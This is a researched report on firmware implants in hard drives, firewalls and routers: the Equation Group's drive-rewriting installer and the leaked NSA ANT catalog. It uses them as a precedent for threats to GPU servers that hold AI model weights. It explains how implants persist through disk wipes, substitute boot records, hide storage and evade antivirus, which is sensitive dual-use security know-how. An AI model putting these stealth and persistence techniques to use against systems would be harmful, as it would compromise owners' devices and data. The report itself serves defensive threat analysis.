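# Hard-drive and peripheral firmware implants as a precedent for compromised AI accelerators

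## Device firmware and why an attacker would hide in it

A firmware implant is hostile code that someone other than the owner has put into the built-in software of a computer component, such as a hard drive, network card or graphics processor (GPU). Internal US National Security Agency (NSA) documents that reached the press in 2013 list several such implants. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported finding tools for rewriting hard-drive firmware on the computers of a few espionage victims. These cases matter for artificial intelligence because companies train and run AI models on servers full of similar components, and a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has the model. How well the hard-drive cases apply to AI hardware depends first on how such devices work.

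### A computer inside the computer

Firmware is software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST. A hard drive needs firmware because, besides the storage medium, it contains a chip that controls reading and writing and corrects errors. This firmware is so complex that Kaspersky's *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there* calls a drive "a small computer by itself".

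For the 2013 paper *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*, Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues took apart an ordinary commercial drive and found a processor, several kinds of memory and a staged start-up process. Permanent code inside the chip runs first and loads a reduced firmware from a small flash memory. The reduced firmware starts enough of the hardware to read the main firmware, which is stored on the magnetic disks in a reserved area that the user cannot reach.

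The host, the main computer the drive belongs to, requests data by block number and takes no part in locating it. *Drive Firmware Security*, a technical guide, explains that the firmware looks up the number in a translation table, finds the physical location on the disk or flash chip and returns the contents. The firmware's own code, tables and logs lie outside the numbered blocks. The operating system has no other route to the disk, so it cannot check whether a firmware implant has returned false data.

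*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft for NIST, lists GPUs and network cards among the devices that typically have rewritable firmware, along with drives, power supplies and some fans. It notes that one system may contain "tens or hundreds" of small controllers. A GPU or network card may also carry a second piece of firmware, which the host's processor loads and runs at start-up.

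### What an attacker gains there

The main attraction is persistence, the ability of an implant to survive reboots, disk wiping and reinstallation of the operating system. Wiping an infected disk overwrites the numbered blocks but leaves the firmware unchanged. Zaddach and colleagues described how this could hurt customers of a hosting company. An attacker rents a server, installs altered firmware on its drive through the ordinary update function and gives the server back. Even if the next customer formats the disk and installs a fresh operating system, the drive will still run the attacker's firmware.

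One way an implant can act is through the boot record, the first sector of a disk, which older computers read and run before the operating system starts. Firmware controls what the host receives when it reads that sector, so altered firmware could in theory infect a newly installed operating system from the start, as Kaspersky pointed out. Zaddach and colleagues noted that integrity checks on the host can catch hostile code once it leaves the firmware and enters the host's memory. Their own design stayed inside the drive and altered data on the way to the disk.

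Firmware is also a good place to hide because antivirus software runs on the host and reads a drive through the drive's firmware. According to Kaspersky, even the functions for checking or replacing the firmware depend on the firmware itself, so an owner who suspects a drive is better off throwing it away.

Many components read and write the host's memory directly, bypassing its processor for speed, which can give them access to data beyond their own. Zaddach and colleagues warned that a hostile drive could use this access to steal encryption keys, unless a hardware filter (an IOMMU) confines the drive to the memory it needs. They wrote that many computers had such a filter in 2013, but few owners switched it on because it slowed the machine.

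However, firmware differs from product to product, so an attacker has to adapt the implant to each targeted device. In the view of Zaddach and colleagues, this had made hardware backdoors less attractive than backdoors in operating systems.

### How a device checks its firmware

Manufacturers defend against altered firmware mainly by firmware signing. The manufacturer attaches a cryptographic signature made with a private key that only it holds, and the device checks the signature with a public key before accepting or running the firmware. Knowing the public key doesn't help an attacker forge a signature. Modern drives often have this protection, according to *Drive Firmware Security*. In 2013, Zaddach and colleagues found evidence of it in only a few storage products.

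The signature check needs a starting point that an attacker cannot change. An attacker who can rewrite a device's public key or the code that does the checking can make forged firmware pass, just as a forger who can replace the specimen card in a bank's file can make forged cheques pass. The starting point for all later signature checks is called the root of trust, and it is fixed in hardware. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In the drive that Zaddach and colleagues took apart, the permanent start-up code could have served as the root of trust, since the processor always begins there.

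In attestation, a device produces a signed report of which firmware it loaded, and another party compares the report with what it expects. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, distinguishes the device that supplies the evidence, the verifier that appraises it and the party that relies on the verdict. In one of its examples, a bank's systems do business only with computers known to be in a good state. An AI company could likewise keep a server out of service until its GPUs and network cards had passed attestation. But if an implant can control the code that writes the report, the report cannot be trusted, so attestation depends on the root of trust as much as firmware signing does.

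### Inside a GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server for training and running AI models, contains many of these small computers. Its eight GPUs are the accelerators, the chips that do the bulk arithmetic.

| Component | Number | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Host processors | 2 | Run the operating system, with 2 to 4 terabytes of memory |
| Accelerators (GPUs) | 8 | Do the model's arithmetic, with 288 gigabytes of memory each |
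| Cluster network cards | 8 | Connect the GPUs to those in other servers |
| Data processing units | 2 | Connect the server to the storage and management networks |
| Cache drives | 8 | Keep temporary copies of data close to the processors |
| Boot drives | 2 | Hold the operating system |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | 1 | Lets administrators manage the server remotely |

The data processing units are network cards with enough computing power to run networking, storage and security services. The BMC is a small separate computer with its own network port. It works even when no operating system is running on the server, and it lets a remote administrator use the server's keyboard, screen and mouse. Anyone who controls it can do much of what a technician at the machine could do.

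NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has 21 entries for firmware with separate version numbers. They cover the GPUs, network cards, BMC, both types of drive and power supplies, with parts from Broadcom, Intel, Delta and Micron as well as NVIDIA. Three of the entries are for external roots of trust, which check other components' firmware. NVIDIA can update their code too, so the fixed starting point for the checks has to be in their hardware. Updating a server from the previous release takes about 45 minutes if the updates run in parallel and two hours if the motherboard's components are updated one at a time. Rewriting firmware is therefore routine maintenance in a cluster. Zaddach and colleagues used the equivalent method on their drive, packing the backdoor into an update file that the manufacturer's tool would install.

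These numbers multiply in a cluster, which contains many servers. NVIDIA (2026) said that Rubin, its next generation of hardware, was ramping into full production at the end of May. Rubin's eight-GPU server keeps the same broad layout. The reference design in NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* groups 72 of these servers into a unit and, in its tested form, scales to 16 units, or 1,152 servers and 9,216 GPUs. A separate network connects all the BMCs, and the design keeps it physically apart from ordinary users.

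While a model runs, its weights are stored in GPU memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. It would fit in the B300's 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, split across the GPUs, with some room left for intermediate results. Operators spread larger models over several servers, and the traffic between those servers passes through the cluster network cards, which in the B300 connect directly to the GPUs.

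GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a lasting copy of the weights must be kept elsewhere, normally on the cluster's shared storage. When a model starts, the weights travel from there across the storage network to the GPUs. NVIDIA's cluster design also uses host memory and local flash drives as caches for stored data, and copies of the weights may remain in either.

Encryption can protect the stored copies, but how well depends on which component holds the key. The B300's cache drives encrypt their own contents. Zaddach and colleagues observed that in such a drive an implant only has to sit on the unencrypted side, and the drive will encrypt and decrypt data for it. Self-encryption is therefore a better defense against theft of the drive than against rewritten firmware. If the host encrypts the files, a drive implant can read only encrypted data. However, the GPU's arithmetic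 units need the weights unencrypted, which is the basic reason to worry about accelerator firmware in particular.

### The NSA units and the grades of evidence

Tailored Access Operations (TAO) is the NSA's hacking unit, according to the leaked documents. ANT is the NSA division whose catalog supplied TAO with implants. The Equation Group is Kaspersky's name for the hackers whose hard-drive firmware tools it disclosed in 2015. Many observers identify the group with the NSA, though Kaspersky did not do so in its report. Woodward (2015) remarked in *Malware infecting hard disk firmware remained hidden for 15 years* that news reports held the agency responsible anyway.

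Public knowledge of firmware implants comes from leaked documents, samples that researchers recovered, and laboratory demonstrations. These sources support different conclusions.

A leaked document is evidence of what an agency told its own staff. If a catalog lists an implant for a device, the agency very probably wanted that capability, and someone there described it as finished or in progress on a given date. But a catalog is a kind of sales brochure, so a listing doesn't prove that the implant worked as described or that anyone used it. Catalogs also go out of date, and readers see only the pages that leaked.

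A sample from a victim's computer is better proof that the code existed and that someone deployed it. For *Equation Group* (2015), Kaspersky recovered two modules for rewriting drive firmware. Their time stamps were from 2010 and 2013, which Kaspersky accepted only provisionally. But a sample may contain only part of the attacker's code. *Drive Firmware Security* notes that Kaspersky documented the installers, not the firmware they installed. Kaspersky acknowledged that it did not know what the altered firmware did.

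Code is not reliable evidence of who wrote it either. The name GROK appeared in one of the group's modules, a keylogger, and Kaspersky pointed out that the same name occurs in connection with a keylogger in documents published by the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Such a match ties a sample to a leak and makes the attribution much stronger, although a forger could in principle plant a name.

Investigators also find samples only where they look. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the Equation Group, using data from its security network and from a command server it had taken over. The company thought it was probably seeing only a small part of the activity, because there were gaps in the version numbers of one of the group's programs. A lack of recovered samples for a type of device is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attacked it.

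Laboratory demonstrations show what is technically possible and roughly how much work it takes. Zaddach and colleagues built a working backdoor for a commercial drive in about ten person-months. It slowed writing by less than 1 percent, a smaller effect than changing the cable had. A demonstration does not show whether any agency has done the same, and it may be less complete than it first appears. The altered firmware became unstable when it had to read several blocks in a row, so the researchers tested the full theft on an emulated drive. In that test, a remote attacker posted comments to a web forum and, on reading them back, received the drive's contents instead. Fetching the server's password file took 40 seconds on average.

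This evidence about drives is only indirect evidence about GPUs. Its strength depends on how closely the two devices resemble each other, especially in who can rewrite their firmware and what data that firmware can reach.

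## How the Equation Group's hard-drive implant worked

Kaspersky discovered the Equation Group while examining a computer in the Middle East that its researchers nicknamed "The Magnet of Threats" because at least five espionage groups had infected it. One file on the machine belonged to none of those groups. The researchers searched for related files and found several generations of spying software, including two modules for rewriting hard-drive firmware. Kaspersky disclosed the modules in February 2015 and wrote that the ability to rewrite firmware went beyond anything it had seen before.

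### The two installers

Both modules are plugins for Windows spying software.

| | Version 3.0.1 | Version 4.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamp | June 2010 | May 2013 |
| Platform it came with | EquationDrug | GrayFish |
| Drive categories | 6 | 12 |
| Makers covered | Maxtor, Samsung, Seagate, Western Digital | The same four, plus Hitachi, Toshiba and makers of solid-state drives such as Micron and OCZ |
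| Sample open to outside researchers | Yes | No |

A category is a family of drives that need the same treatment, so one maker can have several. According to the analysis in *Drive Firmware Security*, the six categories in version 3.0.1 are two each from Seagate and Western Digital and one each from Maxtor and Samsung.

The modules have the same two functions, which are to write new firmware to a drive and to give the attackers' other programs access to hidden storage on it. The new firmware comes in a separate file, and Kaspersky never obtained one. "We don't have the firmware itself," its researcher Vitaly Kamluk said in a talk in Cancun, according to the security news site Threatpost. Ten years later, Seeker (2025), in *Analysis of Equation Group's nls_933w.dll*, spent more than two months taking the older module apart but could go no further without the firmware.

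Nobody has publicly documented the implant itself, only its installer. Outsiders know about the implant's behavior only from traces in the installer and one page of a leaked NSA catalog.

### From first infection to full control

The group reprogrammed the drive's firmware only at the end of a longer operation. It first had to get a program onto the target's computer, and it used infected CDs, USB sticks and hacked websites. Even at this stage, it could choose its targets. On some Islamist discussion forums, Kaspersky found a hidden script that attacked only logged-in visitors and skipped those from certain internet providers in Jordan, Turkey and Egypt. The script sent each visitor's username to the group's server, so the group could choose whom to attack.

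The attackers usually began by installing a small program that Kaspersky named DoubleFantasy. It checked whether the computer belonged to the intended person and kept a way in while the attackers decided whether to go further. Antiy's *A Trojan That Modifies Hard Drive Firmware* (2015), from a Chinese security company, lists what the program sent back to the attackers: network addresses, the registered owner of the Windows copy, the installed software and more than a dozen other items. The program also checked for 13 security products. If the target was of no interest, the attackers could order the program to delete itself and remove its traces.

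For a confirmed target, the attackers installed a full spying platform. EquationDrug, which Kaspersky dated to between 2003 and 2013, resembled a small operating system, with a central program and plugins that operators could add and remove over the internet. In a later article, Kaspersky listed 30 of these plugins, including a keystroke recorder, a tool for capturing network traffic, and the firmware installer. The plugins' serial numbers had many gaps, so the attackers had evidently built more than Kaspersky found.

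EquationDrug could not run directly on newer versions of Windows, so the group moved to GrayFish, which could. GrayFish altered the disk's boot record, which let it control every stage of Windows' start-up. It encrypted its modules and the stolen data and stored them in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. This made GrayFish very hard for antivirus software to detect, but a thorough wipe of the disk would still have removed it. An implant in the drive's firmware could reinstall it after such a wipe.

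The operators controlled the operating system before they turned to the drive. They did not need a programming error in the drive, because they used its own update function, a weakness Kamluk called "a flaw in the design". On these drives, an attacker who controlled the host and knew how the firmware worked could rewrite it.

### Identifying the drive and rewriting it

The installer has two layers. A small driver runs inside the Windows kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, and does little except pass commands to the drive. A larger library selects the commands for each type of drive.

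*Drive Firmware Security* found that in version 3.0.1, the library accepts about twenty kinds of request and carries them out one at a time. These include listing the drives in the computer, selecting one by serial number, copying out part of its firmware and writing to it. An operator or a program on the attackers' server made many of the decisions, choosing the next step after seeing the result of the last.

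This division of labor probably helped the operators avoid mistakes and protect their code. Writing the wrong firmware to a drive can ruin it, and a dead drive on an important target's computer would attract attention. Because the operators controlled each step remotely, they could check the drive's exact model and firmware before changing anything. They could also keep the altered firmware, the most valuable part, off the victim's computer until they were ready to install it, which may be one reason no researcher has published a copy.

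When a request selects a drive, the library sends the drive a standard identification command and compares the response with each of its six categories in turn. Seeker observed this in a virtual machine, where the module read the simulated drive's name, found no match among the makers it recognizes, and stopped. Antiy's analysts saw the same identity check when they ran the module.

Seeker and *Drive Firmware Security* differ on how the driver is installed. In Seeker's tests, the module failed to install its driver because it tried to save it to a location that could not exist. Seeker took this for a decoy meant to waste an analyst's time, and concluded that an operator loaded the driver by hand. But *Drive Firmware Security* describes a request to install the driver, and a separate set-up step in which the spying platform connects the module to itself and the module decrypts text it will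 need later. Seeker started the module with a homemade loader instead of the platform, so the bad location may result from running the module without its normal set-up.

The module wrote firmware differently depending on the drive's manufacturer. On Seagate drives, Kaspersky saw a sequence that included the standard command for firmware updates. For every manufacturer, the module also relied on many commands that had never been published.

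The most detailed account concerns a family of Western Digital drives that first went on sale in the mid-2000s. *Drive Firmware Security* reports a test of the module on a laptop drive from this family, manufactured in April 2010, two months before the module's time stamp. These drives keep some firmware in a small flash memory and the rest in the reserved area of the disk, much like the drive that Zaddach and colleagues took apart. The module's copying function read the flash memory and then looked for 29 items in the reserved area, mostly pieces of firmware and logs. It found 24 of them on the test drive.

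The writing function takes a file in the same general format but rejects any file that contains a copy of the flash memory, so on these drives the implant most likely went into the firmware stored on the disk, not the flash memory. The function can also remove a piece of firmware from the drive's internal list, so that the drive no longer finds it. *Drive Firmware Security* concluded that the attackers probably used this function to install the implant. The evidence is good because the function does exactly what an installation would need, but the conclusion is still an inference, since no one outside the group has a file to give it.

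### What the altered firmware did

*IRATEMONK* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the text of the leaked catalog page for an implant of the same name. According to the page, the implant sits in a hard drive's firmware and gets its code to run by giving the host a substitute boot record when the computer powers on. The substitute then delivers a payload, called "the implant installer", which puts the main spying software onto the computer. The page adds that operators could set how often the payload ran.

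The firmware implant's task was therefore to reinstall the software platform that did most of the spying.

The security researcher Nicholas Weaver explained in a comment under Schneier's post why an attacker would keep a hostile boot record in firmware. An ordinary hostile boot record sits on the disk, where an investigator can find it by starting the computer from a CD and reading the first sector. Firmware can return the hostile version only when the computer powers up and the clean version at all other times. Weaver pointed out that this trick is limited because a drive cannot detect whether it is powering up normally or in another machine where someone is examining it.

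No one has published an observation of this substitution on a real victim's drive, but the installer provides indirect evidence for it. *Drive Firmware Security* found that the module manages a data store in the drive's reserved area, with a table of contents and separate compartments. The probable installation function fills a large compartment and an accompanying small one for settings. The paper's most likely explanation is that the large compartment held the code that the host ran from the substituted boot record. If so, the settings could include how often to run that code, which would fit the catalog page, though nobody has decoded them.

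A second large compartment seems to have been meant for storing arbitrary files, since the module reads and writes its contents without interpreting them. Kaspersky had already reported that the plugin gave access to hidden sectors, and they were probably used for this storage. An operator could keep stolen documents or passwords there until there was a chance to collect them.

The module's own limits allow about 34 megabytes of storage per compartment. That is plenty for encryption keys or text, but a trillion-parameter model can occupy a terabyte, roughly 30,000 times as much. A thief could not have used this design to store such a model's weights, and would have needed to send them out while copying them or steal something smaller, such as a password to the place where the weights are kept.

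A drive implant can in principle also change the owner's data, as the backdoor built by Zaddach and colleagues did. But the analysts who studied the Equation Group's installer found no evidence that its implant altered ordinary files, and the catalog page does not list altering files as a feature.

### A routine that looks for an implant

One part of the installer may be the closest thing to direct evidence of the missing firmware. In 2015 Kaspersky noticed that, on Western Digital drives, the module read some data and searched it for "no-operation" instructions, which do nothing. Kaspersky mentioned this in a single sentence, as part of its description of how the module reprogrammed the drive. It was natural to guess that the search served this purpose, because programmers often leave such instructions as padding, and someone who wants to insert code can overwrite them without breaking anything.

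*Drive Firmware Security* interprets the routine differently. In its account, the data come from the drive's working memory, where the firmware runs. Near the start of that memory is a short table that determines where the drive's processor goes when certain events occur. A few of the table's slots are unused, and the module looks there for any of four patterns. If it finds one, it uses a nearby number as the location of the hidden store on the disk and reads the store from there.

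The number is in a format peculiar to the Equation Group's tool. A new drive has no hidden store, so its firmware does not need to store the address of one. None of the four patterns matched on the 2010 test drive. On this reading, the implant left the address in an unused slot so that the installer could find its data later, and the four patterns correspond to different versions of the altered firmware. The routine would then communicate with an implant that is already running.

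This explanation is more convincing than Kaspersky's because it accounts for what the module does next with the number. It also fits Kaspersky's remark that the module used the result in later writes, since an operator would need the address both to read from the hidden store and to write to it. But the test used only one uninfected drive, and only a victim's drive could show which explanation is right.

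If this reading is correct, the developers must have designed finished implants for this drive family, because the installer can detect them from outside. The operators could also have returned to an infected drive months later to update the stored payload or collect the hidden files without rewriting the firmware, which was the riskiest part of the operation.

*Drive Firmware Security* judged that the tool had probably been in development for at least several years before 2010, because it handled many drive types and did so consistently. The code for each type supplies a few basic actions, such as reading or writing one place on the disk, and all the types share the rest of the code. This design made it easier to add new drives, and the group doubled the number of drive categories in the three years between the two versions.

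### How many drives the group infected

As far as outsiders can tell, the Equation Group used its hard-drive implant on very few machines. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group's malware as a whole, in over 30 countries, including governments, telecommunications companies, energy firms and nuclear researchers. Many of the infected machines were servers. Because the infections had a self-destruct mechanism, Kaspersky thought the total over the years was probably in the tens of thousands. Some samples also carried dated labels with what looked like a running counter. If the counter rose by one per infection, the group was infecting about 2,000 users a month in 2008.

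By comparison, Kaspersky identified only "a few victims" that the group had targeted with the firmware module. It did not give a number, but a few out of 500 would be around 1 percent. Kamluk said the module was too valuable to risk exposing, so the group saved it for "somebody very important". Antiy reached a similar view because the attackers wrote firmware only after the earlier programs had sent back information and someone had judged the target worth it.

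The real number of infected drives could be higher. The installer was a plugin that operators could load, use and remove, and one of its requests uninstalls its driver. If they removed it after a successful infection and left the implant behind, a search for the installer would find nothing. The number could also be lower. An installer on a computer shows that the group meant to rewrite a drive there, or at least prepared to, but without firmware from a victim's drive, it does not prove that the rewriting succeeded.

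Still, the undercount would have to be very large for this to have been a tool of mass surveillance. The group had a way to survive a disk wipe on most major brands of drive, but it seems not to have used it in the great majority of its known operations.

### Who built it

The case for attributing the recovered module to the NSA starts with its match to the catalog page. *Der Spiegel* published the page in December 2013, more than a year before Kaspersky's report, and Schneier dated it to 2008.

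| | IRATEMONK page | Version 3.0.1 of the module |
|---|---|---|
| Drive makers | Maxtor, Samsung, Seagate, Western Digital | The same four |
| Delivery | UNITEDRAKE or STRAITBAZZARE, together with SLICKERVICAR, uploads the firmware | EquationDrug loads the installer, which writes the firmware |
| Effect | Substitutes the boot record at power-on | Stores a payload, probably for this purpose |
| Hidden storage for files | None listed | Present |
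| Limits | Systems without RAID hardware | Six drive families |

The list of makers is the most specific point of agreement. The overlap is less surprising because all four were well-known brands, but both lists also leave out Hitachi and Toshiba, whose drives the group covered by 2013. The exclusion of RAID hardware, which combines several drives into one and is common in servers, is consistent with the page's description of IRATEMONK as a product for desktops and laptops.

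The delivery methods are also similar. The catalog describes a large spying tool and a helper that install the firmware, and in the recovered samples a large spying platform and a plugin do this. If these are the same system, the plugin Kaspersky recovered is probably the helper, SLICKERVICAR, and IRATEMONK is the name of the firmware that is still missing. People often call the plugin "IRATEMONK", which confuses it with the firmware.

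The catalog page doesn't mention hidden storage, but another leaked document may describe it. A commenter on Kaspersky's announcement quoted from what they described as a 2006 list of NSA projects for interns. One project was to alter a drive's firmware so that the drive reported only half its capacity, leaving the other half for covert storage. The module also hides storage, but it uses a reserved area rather than half the disk.

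For some observers, the catalog was enough to identify the Equation Group as the NSA. Sean (2015) did so in *The Equation Group Equals NSA / IRATEMONK*, a post for the security company F-Secure, the day after Kaspersky's announcement. Schneier (2015), in *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools*, was slightly more careful and called the group "almost certainly the NSA". Weaver had predicted a year earlier that anyone who found such an implant would know at once whose it was.

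On the day of the announcement, Menn (2015), in *Russian researchers expose breakthrough U.S. spying program*, reported for Reuters that the NSA had worked out how to hide spying software in hard drives. A former NSA employee told Reuters that Kaspersky's analysis was correct. A second former intelligence operative confirmed that the agency had developed the technique, but did not know which operations had used it. The NSA declined to comment. Both sources were anonymous, but their accounts are a separate line of evidence because they do not depend on comparing code names or drive lists.

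The group's Fanny worm also links it to Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Fanny used two previously unknown Windows flaws before Stuxnet did, and Kaspersky concluded that the two sets of developers were either the same or working closely together. Reuters described Stuxnet as an NSA-led operation. This evidence concerns the group as a whole, but it also applies to the firmware module because the module was a plugin for the group's own platforms.

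The letters "UR" also appear in several text strings in EquationDrug and could stand for UNITEDRAKE. Schneier relayed the comparison in *ShadowBrokers Releases NSA UNITEDRAKE Manual* after a group calling itself the ShadowBrokers leaked that tool's instructions in 2017. The capabilities of UNITEDRAKE, SLICKERVICAR and two other catalog tools appear to match those Kaspersky found, although the samples don't contain the full code names. The contents page of the NSA's *UNITEDRAKE Manual* (2017) lists a server, a client and plug-in modules, a structure much like EquationDrug's. One of UNITEDRAKE's modules was called GROK, like the keylogger in Kaspersky's samples, but Kaspersky had already been using the name in public for two years when the manual leaked.

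The dates inside the files don't reliably show where the developers worked. Kaspersky found that the time stamps on EquationDrug's files fitted the working week of developers three or four hours behind Greenwich, if they started at eight or nine in the morning. Some labels in the samples also give local times four hours behind Greenwich. That is summer time on the US east coast, where the NSA has its headquarters, but it is also the time in parts of Canada and South America. Developers can also change the stamps, as the firmware module shows. Its driver is dated 23 August 2001, but *Drive Firmware Security* found that the developers had compiled it with a version of Microsoft's tools released in February 2002. Kaspersky's list of the developers' working days includes that false date.

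Kaspersky's products blocked the Fanny worm in December 2008, five years before the catalog became public, so the group was not an invention based on the leak. A forger could have copied the catalog's drive list and backdated a file, but the catalog page is only a few sentences long and doesn't explain the hard part, which is how to rewrite a drive's firmware.

The NSA therefore almost certainly had a working hard-drive implant, and the Equation Group very likely was the NSA or worked for it. The module Kaspersky recovered probably installed the product described on the catalog page, but this inference rests on resemblance. The names IRATEMONK and SLICKERVICAR do not appear in the recovered files, and no one can compare the catalog's description with the firmware.

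## What the leaked NSA catalog lists and how its implants were installed

The IRATEMONK page is one of 49 pages from the NSA's *ANT Product Data* catalog that *Der Spiegel* published at the end of December 2013. Each page covers one product, usually with a short description, a diagram, a status and a unit cost. Other pages describe firmware implants for servers, firewalls and routers, which resemble the equipment in an AI cluster more than a laptop's hard drive does. The pages are dated from June 2008 to April 2009, and the NSA had marked them to stay secret until 2032.

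*Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014) compared the document to a mail-order catalog, with prices from nothing to $250,000. It also lists phone implants, fake mobile phone masts and a doctored monitor cable that shows the NSA what is on the screen. *Der Spiegel*'s *NSA's Secret Toolbox* (2014) warned that the catalog was out of date, that some of the servers and phones in it were no longer sold, and that the magazine had very likely seen only part of it.

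None of the published pages covers GPU or network card firmware. In 2008 GPUs were used mostly for graphics and few servers had one, so the omission is weak evidence about what the agency built later.

### Who leaked the catalog

*Der Spiegel* did not explain how it got the documents, as Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* noted at the time. Many readers assumed they came from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files in 2013.

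The blog post *Are the Shadow Brokers identical with the Second Source* (2017) gives reasons to doubt that Snowden leaked the catalog. Newspapers and magazines usually credited Snowden when they used his files, but *Der Spiegel* did not credit him for the catalog. The article's byline named Jacob Appelbaum and not Laura Poitras, who normally supplied the magazine with Snowden documents. The journalist James Bamford, who had access to Snowden's collection, searched it and found no reference to the catalog. There was probably a second leaker, whom nobody has publicly identified.

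The same post suggested that this person was also the source for the ShadowBrokers, the group that later leaked the UNITEDRAKE manual. At the time, only these two sets of leaked documents included slides from the NSA's center in Texas. But the link is speculative, because updates to the post report another blogger's doubts and a later clue pointing to Russian intelligence.

The catalog's source is unknown, so its authenticity rests on other evidence. The NSA did not dispute it. The agency told *Der Spiegel* that TAO was "a unique national asset" and declined to discuss specific allegations. Better evidence came in August 2016, when the ShadowBrokers released a collection of NSA hacking code. *Der Spiegel* had described such tools in 2013, but Fortune (2016) pointed out that nobody had published the software itself before. The security researcher Matt Suiche noted that names in the code matched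 names in the catalog, including JETPLOW, an implant for Cisco firewalls. A forger could have copied the names, but it would have been harder to fake the working firewall attacks released with them.

### The firmware implants on offer

Apart from IRATEMONK, the catalog lists twelve implants that hide in or start from the firmware of a computer or network device. On servers and PCs, this firmware is usually the BIOS, which is stored on the motherboard and runs before the operating system.

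| Device class | Code name | Target | Function | Status | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and PCs | DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge servers | Reinstalls spying software from the BIOS | Deployed | $0 |
| | IRONCHEF | HP ProLiant server | Works with a hardware implant to restore deleted spying software | Ready | $0 |
| | SWAP | Windows, Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris machines | Reinstalls spying software from the BIOS and a hidden part of the disk | Deployed | $0 |
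| Firewalls | JETPLOW | Cisco PIX and ASA | Restores a software implant, or opens a back door | "Widely deployed" | $0 |
| | HALLUXWATER | Huawei Eudemon | Opens a back door | Deployed | Not listed |
| | FEEDTROUGH | Juniper NetScreen | Restores one or two software implants | Deployed on "many" targets | Not listed |
| | GOURMETTROUGH | Certain Juniper firewalls | Restores a software implant | Deployed on "many" targets | $0 |
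| | SOUFFLETROUGH | Juniper SSG 300 and 500 | Restores a software implant, or opens a back door | Deployed | $0 |
| Routers | HEADWATER | Huawei routers | Opens a back door and examines traffic | Ready | Not listed |
| | SCHOOLMONTANA | Juniper J-series | Restores a software implant | Ready | Not listed |
| | SIERRAMONTANA | Juniper M-series | Restores a software implant | In development | Left blank |
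| | STUCCOMONTANA | Juniper T-series | Restores a software implant | In development | Left blank |

The NSA described seven of the twelve implants as deployed. It seems to have distinguished deployment from release, because the catalog lists two phone implants as released but not deployed. IRONCHEF, HEADWATER and SCHOOLMONTANA, which it did not describe as deployed, were therefore probably finished but unused in mid-2008, although the short status lines may be incomplete. The agency had adopted HEADWATER for a joint project with the CIA to exploit Huawei's network equipment. The last two implants were due for release by the end of November 2008, but the catalog does not show whether they were released on time.

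Even for the deployed implants, the catalog gives no number of infected devices, so "widely" and "many" do not support any estimate of scale.

Like IRATEMONK, DEITYBOUNCE reinstalled other spying software. When the server powered on, the code in the BIOS ran while the operating system was loading and delivered an installer. It used System Management Mode, in which the processor suspends the operating system and runs BIOS code that the operating system cannot observe. The catalog page lists only four Dell models, six BIOS versions and three versions of Windows. DEITYBOUNCE covered servers with RAID hardware, which IRATEMONK did not, so the two implants may have been meant to complement each other.

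IRONCHEF used a hardware implant that could communicate by radio from inside an HP server. If someone removed the spying software from the server, operators at a listening post could use the radio link to get back into the machine, find out why the software was gone and reinstall it. The link did not need an internet connection and would have survived a disk wipe.

Most of the firewall implants had two layers. The first, called BANANAGLEE, was ordinary software that ran inside the firewall's operating system and gathered information or took commands. A reboot or an upgrade could remove it, so a second implant restored it each time the device started. JETPLOW, one of these second implants, did this by modifying Cisco's operating system as it loaded. If the owner had installed a version that BANANAGLEE did not support, JETPLOW could open a simpler back door so that the operators could regain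 full access later.

FEEDTROUGH handled the same problem more cautiously. At every start, it checked the Juniper firewall's operating system against a built-in list. It installed the spying software if it found a match and otherwise let the firewall start normally. This reduced the risk of crashing the firewall and drawing attention to the implant. But a routine upgrade by the owner could leave the implant idle until the NSA added the new version to the list. According to the JETPLOW page, that implant's availability also depended on the version of Cisco's software.

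The Huawei implants used the devices' own upgrade functions, as the Equation Group's installer did on some hard drives. HALLUXWATER was installed as an upgrade to the firewall's start-up firmware. At the next reboot, it inserted a back door into the code that handles incoming traffic. An operator could use the back door to read and change the firewall's memory and run code. According to the catalog, the back door survived later upgrades of the operating system and the start-up firmware.

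The three MONTANA implants for Juniper routers were in the BIOS. These routers kept their operating system on a removable flash card, so replacing the card left the implant in place.

Unlike a drive implant, an implant in a firewall or router could intercept much of a network's traffic, because that traffic passes through the device. HEADWATER, for example, could capture and examine every packet passing through the router. A network card in an AI cluster also sits in the path of valuable data, so the firewall and router entries are a closer precedent for it than IRATEMONK is.

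### What a price of $0 leaves out

Six of the twelve implants are listed at a unit cost of $0. Listing prices is odd for an internal catalog. Techdirt's *Leaked Documents Show NSA Compromising Computer Hardware And Communication Technology* cites the prices as a sign that ANT also supplied other agencies, because cost would not matter if the NSA were the only customer. That is possible, but divisions of one agency may also have to account to each other for equipment.

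The catalog does not define "unit cost". The most natural reading is the cost of supplying one more copy, which for software is close to nothing. The entries for hardware fit this, because a physical copy costs money to make and most of them quote a price, either for one device or for a batch. These are some of the hardware implants in NSA's *ANT Product Data*:

| Hardware implant | What it is | Batch price | Price each |
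|---|---|---|---|
| COTTONMOUTH-I | USB plug with a hidden radio | $1,015,000 for 50 | $20,300 |
| COTTONMOUTH-III | Combined network and USB socket with a hidden radio | $1,248,000 for 50 | $24,960 |
| FIREWALK | Network socket that copies traffic and inserts its own | $537,000 for 50 | $10,740 |
| TRINITY | Miniature computer for use inside other implants | $625,000 for 100 | $6,250 |
| HOWLERMONKEY | Small radio for use inside other implants | $30,000 for 40 | $750 |

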